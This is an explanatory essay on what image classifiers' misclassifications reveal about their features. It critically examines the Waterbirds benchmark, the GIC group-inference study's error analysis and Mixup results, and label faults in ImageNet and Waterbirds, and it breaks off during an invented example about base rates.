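# What an image classifier's misclassifications reveal about the features it uses

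## Image classifiers, spurious correlations and the Waterbirds images

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Most are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts these settings using many images that people have already labelled, until the output mostly matches the labels. A misclassification occurs when the classifier returns the wrong label.

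The network computes many intermediate quantities between the pixels and the label. A feature is a property of the image that a classifier computes and that can affect its output, such as whether the animal has a hump or how much of the picture is yellow. Training produces these features without a programmer choosing them, so anyone who wants to know which ones matter has to find out afterwards. Misclassifications are an obvious place to start, since almost every test of a classifier produces some and they often look alike.

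*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells the standard example of a spurious correlation. People mostly photograph camels in deserts and cows in pastures, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs tends to call a cow a camel when the cow stands against a yellow background. A spurious correlation is an association between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Here, the spurious attribute is the background. Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious", but machine learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers and found a causal framing in 12, the objection that the correlation fails to generalise in 126, and the objection that it is irrelevant to the task in 104.

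### How Waterbirds was made

Ordinary photographs of cows differ in too many ways at once to show which features a classifier has learned to use. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore chose the backgrounds themselves when they built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with CUB, a collection of bird photographs with species names and a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans, puffins and mallards, as "waterbird" and every other species as "landbird". They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds came from the ocean and natural lake categories, and the land backgrounds came from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest.

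In the training set, 95% of waterbirds went onto water and 95% of landbirds onto land. That yields 4,795 training images in four groups, where a group is all the images that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73%) | 184 (4%) |
| Waterbird | 56 (1%) | 1,057 (22%) |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which the training correlation fails. In the validation and test images, half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water, so the combinations that are rare in training are common enough to measure.

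Many studies pair Waterbirds with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

*SpurLens* (2025), which tested multimodal language models on Waterbirds without training them on it, cautions that such models may err because birds pasted onto backgrounds look unnatural, regardless of what the background shows. Results on Waterbirds also may not hold on other benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations and found that scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. The method that did best on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++.

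### Why ordinary training can favour the background

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ). Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the classifier, and ℓ a loss that grows as the output gets further from the label. The formula gives every image equal weight and has no term for backgrounds or groups.

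In Waterbirds, a classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. Only the other 240 images provide evidence against relying on the background. Average performance on new images of the same kind gives no reason to drop the background either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, a trade-off between test loss and dependence on the spurious feature, so some dependence can reduce test loss as long as the data keep the same correlations.

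A classifier that learned to recognise the bird perfectly would do better than 95%, but training can still produce one that relies on the background. Bell and colleagues name three things that matter: how strongly the attribute and label are correlated, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how hard the intended task is. A strong correlation is not enough on its own, because a network that sees only greyscale images cannot exploit a link between colour and label. When Bell and colleagues added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, making them harder to exploit, the spurious correlation contributed less to the difficulty of the task. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the same account in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*: ERM will favour the spurious attribute if it is easier to learn.

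LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked this out in full for a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts the label alone. The third number equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. Training adjusts the network in small steps, one batch of examples at a time. The network's weight on the third number grows exponentially at first. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin using that number alone, so the loss on them shrinks, learning slows, and the network's response to the first two numbers stays suppressed. As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority of examples, where the third number equals the label, and to 0 on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as would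 be enough to learn the correct rule if the third number carried no information.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, but Waterbirds has a fixed minority share of 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the proper rule while keeping the spurious one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports the same order: the part of the output that comes from spurious features settles much sooner than the part that comes from core features.

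The results on Waterbirds itself fit this picture. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM and recorded worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on. After a single pass through the training data, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The pure background rule would score 95% and 0%. After 300 passes the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. (These averages weight each group by its share of the training set. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, an error rate of 40% there costs the average less than half a percentage point, which is why an average can look so healthy.)

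By then the network also classified every training image correctly, including all 240 exceptions, yet it still failed on new images of the same sort. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest that a large enough model can use the background to classify most images and memorise the rest individually. They studied models trained with extra weight on the rare groups. On artificial data with a clean spurious feature and a noisy core feature, large models did badly on the minority, and the harm from size went away when they replaced the spurious feature with noise. They add that the explanation assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core one, which need not hold in real images. Because a fully trained network may make no errors on its training set, the errors to examine have to come from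 images it has not seen.

### Which images separate the bird from the background

A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background would both label a gull over the ocean "waterbird", so a correct answer on that image doesn't show which feature a classifier uses. If the same gull is pasted onto a bamboo forest, the first classifier still returns "waterbird", but the second returns "landbird". Only images like this, where the bird and background suggest different labels, can distinguish the two classifiers. Errors on these minority-group images are informative because reliance on the background would produce them, while reliance on the bird would produce correct answers.

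A real classifier usually follows neither a pure background rule nor a reliable bird rule. A worst-group accuracy of 60% is far too high for the first and far too low for the second. The network may add up evidence from the bird and the background, so that a clearly visible gull outweighs the forest but a small or oddly posed one does not.

Errors in a minority group can also have causes other than the background. Fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds, so a classifier may lean towards "landbird" when an image provides little evidence, whatever the scene. The rarity of the label affects waterbirds on water too, so if the classifier gets those right but fails on waterbirds over land, rarity alone cannot explain the errors. When the classifier mislabels a landbird in a forest, the bird and background both point to the correct label, so the error must have some other cause,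 perhaps a poor cut-out.

### Core or spurious, semantic or superficial

Even if the errors do point to the background, the classifier may be responding to the colour blue rather than recognising water, since oceans and lakes are very often blue. Two distinctions are easily confused here, one between bird and background and the other between water and blue.

One sense of "spurious" is that a feature is irrelevant to the task. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to occur alongside it, like the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. Which features are core therefore depends on what the labels are for. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds is built on the assumption that the background is irrelevant. If the same images were labelled "water scene" and "land scene", the lake would be core and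 the bird spurious.

The other distinction concerns what kind of property the classifier responds to. Semantic content is what the image depicts, such as a lake, a forest or a gull. A superficial cue is a low-level property, such as colour or texture, that tends to accompany some content without being that content. The two distinctions cross, and for the bird task all four combinations are possible:

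| | Semantic content | Superficial cue |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Recognising the bird as a gull | Responding to patches of white and grey in the plumage |
| Spurious | Recognising a lake behind the bird | Responding to a large blue area behind the bird |

The literature does not always distinguish surface features, such as texture, from the things an image depicts. Ye and colleagues give "background, texture, and secondary objects" as examples of non-essential features. All three may be spurious, but a classifier would need quite different abilities to respond to them.

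Colour helps indicate whether a scene contains water, so a classifier might use it as a substitute for recognising water. *Global Cross-Modal Geo-Localization* (2026), which matches descriptions and images to places, uses the distribution of colours in a scene to help tell vegetation from water, but notes that the colours shift with the camera and the conditions. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015) says that colour is a better indicator of scene type than of object category. In a late layer of a network trained on Places, the source of the Waterbirds backgrounds, background colour accounted for about as much of the variation as object colour. In two other networks, AlexNet and VGG, object colour accounted for much more of the variation than background colour.

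The preference for easy features also seems to favour blue, though only weakly. A patch of colour is simpler to detect than a lake, but the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had already been trained on other images and may have already learned features that respond to water itself. Recognising a lake might then be only slightly harder for them than detecting blue.

The minority groups of Waterbirds also don't show whether a classifier detects water or the colour blue. A gull on a bamboo forest background has no water behind it and usually no blue either. Separating the two requires images that contain only one of them, such as a grey sea, a green pond or a forest clearing under a wide blue sky. Even then, the direction of the error matters, because a classifier that labels a land scene with a large blue area "water" may be detecting blue, or may recognise lakes and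 have mistaken the scene for one. Han and Zou's 2024 study of GIC, a method that trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute without attribute labels, bases its claim of semantic recognition on errors of this kind.

### Represented and used

A network can also compute a feature without relying on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the information that can be read from a network's internal state from the information that affects its behaviour. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, give an example using Waterbirds. They took networks trained on other images and found that a simple linear model could predict both bird type and background type well from the same internal state. The networks therefore represent both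 features, but this doesn't show which one a classifier built on top will depend on.

A classifier uses a feature if changing only that feature changes the prediction. To test whether a classifier uses the background of a Waterbirds image, one can replace the lake behind a gull with a forest and leave the gull unchanged. If the prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird", the classifier uses something about the background. But the swap removes both the water and the color blue, so the test does not show which of them affected the prediction.

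## The GIC study, in which blue land scenes were labelled water

Most methods that make a classifier less dependent on the background require a group label for each training image, and labelling backgrounds by hand is slow and expensive. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, propose GIC, which infers the groups by training a small extra classifier to predict the background. Each image's group combines its predicted background with its known bird label, and a separate method uses these groups to train a more robust bird classifier. A simpler approach, *Just Train Twice* (2021), trains an ordinary classifier by ERM and treats the images it misclassifies as the minority groups.

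Some of GIC's predicted backgrounds are wrong. Han and Zou looked at the misclassified images and concluded that GIC recognises what a scene depicts.

### How GIC learns a background label without examples

Han and Zou start with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, and train it further on Waterbirds. They pass each image through this network and keep z, the list of numbers that would normally go into the network's last layer. The background classifier is a single new layer that computes weighted sums of the numbers in z and turns them into a probability. It can only reweigh what the ResNet-50 has computed, so whatever it picks up about backgrounds must already be in z. (For CelebA they skip the further training and use the ImageNet network unchanged.)

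Training chooses the weights of the new layer to maximise

I(y; ŷₛ) + γ · KL( P_train(y | ŷₛ) ‖ P_comp(y | ŷₛ) )

where y is the bird label, ŷₛ is the predicted background, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. For both Waterbirds and CelebA, γ is 10.

The correlation term, I(y; ŷₛ), is the mutual information between the bird label and the predicted background in the training images, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A layer that predicted the background would score well, but one that predicted the bird would score better, so this term alone can't produce a background classifier.

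The spurious term, which contains the KL divergence, is meant to prevent that. It needs a comparison dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions than in the training set, which for Waterbirds is the validation set. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares what the predicted background indicates about the bird in the training data with what it indicates in the comparison data.

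Han and Zou use a toy example in their conference slides. The training set has ten landbirds on land and eight waterbirds on water, and the comparison set has six images of each of the four combinations. If the layer predicts the background, its output determines the type of bird in the training set, but both types are equally likely in the comparison set, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the layer predicts the bird, its output determines the type in both sets, so the divergence is zero. The spurious term therefore favours an output whose connection with the bird label weakens outside the training set.

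Mutual information is hard to estimate, so Han and Zou minimise the cross-entropy between y and ŷₛ, which raises a lower bound on the mutual information. When the comparison images have no bird labels, Han and Zou compare the distributions of z instead of y. Cross-entropy against y is also the standard loss for training a bird classifier. If γ were zero, or if the comparison set had the same group proportions as the training set, GIC would reduce to ERM.

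Neither term of the objective contains information about water. GIC has two outputs, and one is treated as "water" only because it tends to occur with waterbirds. If the oceans and lakes are mostly blue and the forests mostly are not, then "mostly blue" also tends to occur with waterbirds in training, and does so much less in the validation set. A layer that detected blue could therefore do nearly as well on both terms as one that detected water. Because the objective doesn't determine which of the two GIC learns, evidence that it recognizes water semantically has to come from elsewhere, mainly from its errors.

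### Which images GIC gets wrong

Han and Zou describe the errors on both image datasets:

| Dataset | True attribute | GIC's label | Share of errors | Traits in the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water | Land | 71.3% | Twigs and branches, ponds among greenery, large tree reflections |
| Waterbirds | Land | Water | 28.7% | Large blue areas |
| CelebA | Woman | Man | 91.7% | Short hair, or a hat hiding long hair |
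| CelebA | Man | Woman | 8.3% | Long hair |

Each pair of percentages adds up to 100%, so the figures appear to divide the errors by direction. On Waterbirds, 28.7% of GIC's mistakes went from land to water, which doesn't mean that GIC mislabels more than a quarter of land scenes with large blue areas.

The percentages also don't show how common the traits are. The paper's captions put each number next to a trait, which makes it sound as if 71.3% of the errors were water scenes full of greenery. In the slides, the same number covers all the water backgrounds that GIC labelled land, whatever they look like. Han and Zou say that most of the extra examples in the appendix share the trait, but they don't give a count or a figure for how often it appears in correctly labelled images.

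The bird may also have influenced the split. Cross-entropy moves GIC's output towards the bird label, so GIC probably mislabels some water backgrounds behind landbirds as land and some land backgrounds behind waterbirds as water. If all its errors on the training images were of this kind, and occurred at the same rate among the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, 76.7% would be water labelled as land and 23.3% land labelled as water. The reported split is 71.3% to 28.7%.

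The same calculation for CelebA uses the 71,629 women without blond hair and the 1,387 blond men. It predicts that 98.1% of errors would go from woman to man; the reported figure is 91.7%. One might also expect GIC to rely on the label in CelebA, because the training and validation sets have almost the same group proportions, so the spurious term can contribute little.

These matches could be coincidences, and they depend on the percentages describing training images. GIC does more than copy the bird label. If it only did that, it would never identify a minority-group image, but Han and Zou report that it finds more than 60% of them on every dataset. Still, GIC may have labelled some of the land scenes water because of a gull in the foreground rather than the blue behind it. Breaking the errors down by bird as well as by background would help show how many.

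### Semantic recognition and three other explanations

GIC's misclassified images resemble the category it assigns them to, a pattern Han and Zou call semantic consistency. For example, a short-haired woman whom GIC labels a man looks like the short-haired men it labels correctly. Han and Zou describe GIC's groups as reasonable but different from human decisions, and they believe the pattern "precisely reflects GIC's accurate recognition of image semantics".

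Some of this resemblance is inevitable. GIC's layer scores each image and labels it "water" if the score is high enough, so a land scene labelled "water" must resemble water scenes in whatever property the score measures. This would be true whether the classifier recognised lakes or added up blue pixels. The resemblance is therefore useful only if we know which property the images share. For this kind of error, Han and Zou name a colour.

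The CelebA errors are a little better for the paper's case. Hair length is part of what a photograph depicts, and detecting it probably takes more than detecting a colour. But hair length is only correlated with gender. Labelling a woman "man" because a hat covers her hair would suggest that GIC relies on such a correlation, which is a weaker achievement than recognising gender accurately.

For Waterbirds, one alternative explanation is that the labels are wrong. Each background is labelled by its category in Places, however little water the photograph shows. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) reports that the backgrounds frequently contain landscapes that are hard to tell apart, such as very small bodies of water that mostly reflect the surrounding trees. The team therefore selected 200 clear land photographs and 300 clear water photographs and generated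 new backgrounds from them.

That example closely matches the tree reflections that GIC misclassified, and Han and Zou also found beaches and coastal cities among its errors. When a photograph shows both land and water, either label is defensible, so GIC's answer doesn't reveal much about what it can recognise. This explanation works less well for the land scenes that GIC labelled water. Some may contain a river or lake, but if the blue area is sky, there is no water to justify the label.

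Another possibility is that GIC responds to blue and green. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller than ResNet-50, trained to classify birds in Waterbirds images. On images where the bird and the background suggested different labels, the networks classified the birds more accurately when the background colour was removed, which suggests that the colour had contributed to their errors. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, as GIC's was, showed the same effect.

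The amount of background also affected accuracy, which rose when the experimenters enlarged the bird or removed patches of the background. In artificial images containing a circle and a square, a network could favour the shape that covered more pixels even when the other shape predicted the label better. A similar effect of size would fit GIC's trouble with large blue areas, but the experiments didn't involve GIC. A test of GIC would need to recolour scenes while keeping their content recognisable, because taking the colour out of a lake also makes it harder to recognise as a lake.

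GIC may also respond to texture. Han and Zou list "striped patterns" among the traits of the water scenes that GIC labelled land, giving tree trunks, branches and humans as examples. People are not a typical feature of land, but a standing person shares a tall, narrow outline with a tree trunk, and the bamboo forests among the land backgrounds are full of upright stems. This is only a remark in a caption, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that GIC was recognising land.

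The third alternative is that these images lie near the decision boundary, where GIC's label switches from one background to the other. Almost any reasonable background classifier would give a middling score to a picture with some water and a lot of greenery, whether it measured colour, texture or content. Small accidents of training would then decide the label, and the errors would mostly show which images are difficult. If GIC gave a blue land scene a 51% probability of being water, the error would mean little, but a 99% probability would be much better evidence that the scene contains something GIC strongly associates with water. Han and Zou do not report these probabilities for the errors.

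The ponds among lush greenery that GIC labelled land are a good test of all these explanations, because a person can usually see that a pond is water:

- If GIC recognises content, it must have recognised the vegetation and either missed the pond or given it less weight. That is possible, but missing the pond would count against the claim that its recognition is accurate.
- If the label is at fault, "land" is a fair answer for a photograph that is mostly trees with a pond in one corner. It is a poor answer when the pond fills the frame.
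- If GIC responds to colour, this is the error to expect, since the scene is mostly green.
- If the images are near the boundary, GIC should get many similar ponds right, and training it again from a different random start should change some of its answers.

Colour most easily explains the errors on ponds, and it also explains the errors in the other direction without a further assumption. Large reflections of trees are similar, because the water has the colours of a forest. But a classifier that recognised forests well and ponds poorly would make the same mistakes. The published examples can't distinguish these two explanations, and the evidence of ambiguous backgrounds makes it likely that at least some of the errors have neither cause.

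### Does semantic consistency help Mixup?

Han and Zou also argue that GIC's errors can be useful. Their argument concerns Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images together with their labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced a version called LISA that uses group labels to choose the pairs. It computes

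x_mix = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and y_mix = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two images, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. On Waterbirds, LISA pairs images with the same bird label and different backgrounds about half the time. Blending a landbird on land with a landbird on water gives a landbird with some of each background, which makes the background a less reliable guide to the label. The rest of the time it pairs different bird labels on the same kind of background, so that the label changes while the background doesn't. For CelebA the method pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of blending the whole picture.

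LISA needs the true group labels. Han and Zou run the same procedure with GIC's labels. This version, GIC with Mixup, performs better than LISA, and they suggest that GIC's labelling errors may explain why. Suppose the procedure has to pair a blond woman with a blond man. With true labels, it may choose a man with long hair, and the mixed image will still combine blond hair with a typically female appearance. GIC's "blond men" include some short-haired blond women. Pairing her with one of these does more to break the association between blond hair and long hair, even though both people are women.

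The study's own worst-group accuracies mostly show the opposite. CMNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits, and CivilComments of online comments that may be toxic.

| Dataset | GIC with Mixup (%) | LISA, with true group labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 0.6 |
| CelebA | 89.4 ± 0.2 | 89.3 ± 1.1 |
| CMNIST | 72.2 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 0.2 |
| CivilComments | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 72.6 ± 0.1 |

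GIC trails LISA by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and leads it by only 0.1 points on CelebA. That lead is no evidence of an advantage, because it is far smaller than the spread in LISA's results. The LISA figures for both datasets are also identical to those Yao and colleagues published, so they may come from that earlier paper rather than from runs made alongside GIC, which would make such a small difference even less meaningful. The version of GIC that uses unlabelled comparison data does similarly, with 85.4% on Waterbirds and 89.5% on CelebA.

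In Han and Zou's experiments, GIC with Mixup, like several competing methods, used the true group labels of the validation set to decide when to stop training the final classifier. Without those labels, its worst-group accuracy fell to 80.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA.

Other results in the paper support the argument better. GroupDRO is a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. On Waterbirds it reaches 89.9% with true groups but 80.2% with GIC's groups, a drop of 9.7 points. On CelebA the drop is 5.1 points. Mixup drops 2.9 points on Waterbirds and none on CelebA, so it seems much less affected by GIC's errors. Han and Zou say that the errors harm methods that resample the groups, because many blond women end up in the small group of supposed blond men.

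But Mixup may simply tolerate errors in the inferred groups. If GIC gets a background wrong, Mixup may blend two landbirds that are both on land, which makes the pair useless but probably does little harm. If semantic consistency particularly benefited Mixup, GIC's lead over other ways of inferring groups should be largest when Mixup follows. Han and Zou compare GIC with one of these, EI, using Mixup and three other training methods. On CelebA, GIC's lead over EI is largest with Mixup, at 4.5 points, compared with 0.4 to 3.3 points with the others. On Waterbirds, the lead is smallest with Mixup, at 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 to 3.0 with the others.

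A more direct test would compare Mixup on the true labels, on GIC's labels, and on true labels with as many random errors added as GIC made. If Mixup worked best with GIC's labels, GIC's errors would be helping. That result would still not show that GIC recognises content. If the bird classifier relies on blue, the most useful groups for Mixup are the ones that separate blue backgrounds from the rest, and a GIC that detected only colour would supply them.

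### Later work on GIC

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the error analysis. Later papers mainly use GIC as a baseline for new methods. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes it in a comparison and describes how it infers groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists it at 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, but these figures are copied from the original paper, so they don't independently confirm its results.

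*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) provides newer evidence on whether inferred groups can beat true ones. It uses a different method, picking out likely minority images in Waterbirds by how sensitive a trained model is to perturbation. Of the 462 training images it flags, 169 belong to a minority group. Rebalancing the training data with these inferred groups gives a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, against 85.8% with the true groups. The true labels worked better here too, but this doesn't directly contradict Han and Zou, whose result was for Mixup rather than rebalancing.

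## Comparing errors with correct predictions

Some of GIC's apparent errors may be labeling mistakes, such as a photograph of a lake labeled "land". Anyone looking for a pattern in the errors should first remove such cases, then compare the remaining errors with the images GIC classified correctly, since a trait that most errors share may be just as common among those images.

### Errors that belong to the labels

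ImageNet provides the best evidence on how many apparent errors are really label faults. Researchers usually score ImageNet classifiers by top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the classifier's top answer matches the single label. But about a fifth of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. If a photograph of an ox beside a barn is labeled only "ox", the answer "barn" counts as wrong. Multi-label accuracy avoids this by accepting any answer that human reviewers judged correct for the image.

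Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent error that ViT-3B, a large image network, made on the roughly 20,000 validation images that earlier reviewers had annotated for multi-label scoring. The network had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% and a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%, which left 676 apparent errors. A panel of five researchers decided that in 298 of these cases, or 44%, the answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was at fault. They sorted the other 378 by type:

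| Type | What the image shows | Share of the 378 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | A class very similar to the predicted one, such as another dog breed | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | Something ImageNet has no class for, such as a chinchilla that the network calls a hamster | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | Typical surroundings of the predicted object, but not the object, such as a desk and monitor without a desktop computer | 13.8% |
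| Non-prototypical | An unusual example of the correct class | 7.9% |

The panel rated 40.7% of the 378 as major errors, which someone who knows the class definitions would find obviously wrong.

The panel chose these types by looking at the images. Its definition of a spurious correlation requires only that surrounding cues "may have been used", so 13.8% is the share of errors that the surroundings could explain. The team also looked up the training images that most resembled some of these errors. The network had called one hammer a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set stood upright or was outdoors. The network also wrongly called one picture a dishwasher, and eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. If those eight carry the label "dishwasher",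 the network learned its mistake from bad training labels.

The shares were fairly similar elsewhere. The panel reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNetV2, a separate test set, and found that 47 were correct answers or had faulty labels. It classed 15.1% of the other 53 as spurious correlations, but that is only eight images. For Greedy Soups, a second network, the figure was 12.9% of 249 errors.

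Vasudevan's team reviewed only images that the networks got wrong. If a label is wrong and the network gives the same wrong answer, the image counts as a correct prediction and the review misses it. Checking labels only among the errors can distort a later comparison, because it lowers the error rate of whichever kind of image has the worst labels. A fair comparison needs the same check on at least a sample of the correct predictions.

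A correct answer does not show that the network recognised the object either. ViT-3B labelled a car in one photograph "taxi", although the only obvious sign that it was one was its yellow colour. The panel identified the city from a landmark bridge in the background, searched for pictures of the city's taxis, and accepted the label because they found the same car model and licence-plate design. However, a network that labels every yellow car a taxi would have given the same answer.

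Some errors may come from a single training image. In one study, 797 validation images were also in the training set, always with a different label. Retraining a ResNet-50 without these duplicates raised its top-1 accuracy on the 797 images from 26.9% to 40.2%. Some of its earlier errors therefore came from learning the other label for the same image, and looking for a shared trait in those errors would be of little use.

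Wrong labels can also produce errors that look alike. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that experts found wrong labels on 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife images. The class "kit fox" refers to one species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the images in the class show young foxes of other species. A classifier that named those species correctly would have a set of "errors" made up almost entirely of fox cubs, and someone inspecting them might conclude that it fails on young animals.

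### How the order of checks changes the shares

Panel reviews are slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the sorting and applied it to 962 networks. The program tries six explanations in a fixed order, from the least severe to the most severe, and stops at the first that fits:

1. **Class overlap:** the answer is an equivalent or broader class, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
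2. **Missing label:** the answer names something else in the picture.
3. **Fine-grained:** the answer and a correct label belong to the same group of similar classes. The team defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. **Fine-grained, out of vocabulary:** at least one of the ten most similar training images belongs to the same group as the answer, and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, prefers a name that is not on ImageNet's list.
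5. **Non-prototypical:** the image is one that Vasudevan's panel marked as an unusual example.
6. **Spurious correlation:** the answer and a correct label appear together in at least two other images. The list has 1,019 such pairs.

The program counts anything left over as an unexplained failure.

The checks for class overlap and missing labels remove errors caused by the labels. Missing labels alone account for up to 60% of top-1 errors. The later percentages are shares of the errors that remain. Fine-grained confusions account for up to 88% of these for organisms and up to 50% for artifacts (man-made things, which make up 522 of the 1,000 classes). Spurious correlations are the second-largest source of artifact errors that Peychev's team identified, at up to 15% for the best networks. Their share is much smaller for organisms.

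Artifacts account for a larger share of errors as networks become more accurate. This could happen even if the number of these errors doesn't increase, as long as other errors disappear faster.

The 15% also depends on the order of the checks. An error that fits both the out-of-vocabulary check and the spurious-correlation check counts as out of vocabulary, because that check comes earlier. Moving the spurious-correlation check to the front could only raise its share. The order matters less for fine-grained errors. Peychev's team left pairs of similar classes off the co-occurrence list, so an error on an image with one correct label can't fit both the fine-grained check and the spurious-correlation check.

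The spurious-correlation category is uncertain. Of ViT-3B's 378 errors, the panel put 52 in this category and the program put 31, but they agreed on only seven. The program classed 22 of the panel's 52 as one of the two fine-grained types, and it might have classed some of these as spurious correlations if it had run its checks in a different order. Another 23 went through every check and remained unexplained, so the order can't account for those. The program and the panel agreed on 73.1% of the errors that the program could explain, but most of the errors they agreed on were fine-grained.

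The program also cannot recognise a spurious correlation unless the cue is itself an ImageNet class. It can connect the answer "ski" with a ski mask, but it has no entry for a large blue area. If a network labelled a scene "lakeside" because of a blue sky, the program would have to assign the error to another type or leave it unexplained.

### Known label faults in Waterbirds

Waterbirds labels the bird and the background separately, and both sets of labels have faults. The small, tree-lined ponds already described are one problem with the backgrounds. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports that some backgrounds already contain birds and that some landbirds are labelled "waterbird". If the dataset's makers pasted a sparrow onto a lake where a duck was swimming, the answer "waterbird" would be partly right, although it would look like reliance on the background.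 *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a new version of Waterbirds that leaves out backgrounds that contain birds.

The mislabelled landbirds may come from a simple programming error. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the CUB species with a "water" or "land" label for each, and it marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, all landbirds, as water. All three names contain the letters "tern", so a program that searched species names for "tern" would match them. The list may not match the Waterbirds labels exactly, but it fits the fault that Asgari Taghanaki's team described.

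A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. CUB has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 each, so three species would contribute about 177. These landbirds would make up nearly 7% of the 2,663 images labelled "waterbird" in Waterbirds. *SwordBench* (2026) reports 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, of which about 43 would be mislabelled. An ERM classifier in *Just Train Twice* got 72.6% of this group right, which leaves about 176 errors. If it called all 43 "landbird", about a quarter of the errors that seem to show reliance on the background would be correct answers. The true share is probably lower, because the classifier trained on the same faulty labels and may have learned to call towhees waterbirds.

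*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. These errors probably do less harm in Waterbirds, since people tend to confuse similar species, and a gull labeled as the wrong gull species is still labeled a waterbird.

### Why a common trait proves little

Suppose a classifier labels backgrounds, as GIC does, and all the reference labels have passed a careful check. With invented numbers, say it labels 50 of 1,000 land scenes "water", and 40 of those 50 misclassified images have large blue areas.

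That looks like strong evidence about blue, but it depends on how many of the 1,000 scenes are blue. If 800 are, then blue scenes make up 80% of the errors and 80% of the images, and the classifier does no worse on them than on the rest. In another collection, only 200 of the 1,000 scenes are blue, and they account for 30 of the 50 errors:

| Invented collection | Scenes | Number | Labelled "water" | Error rate |
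|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is common | Blue | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| | Not blue | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Blue is rare | Blue | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| | Not blue | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

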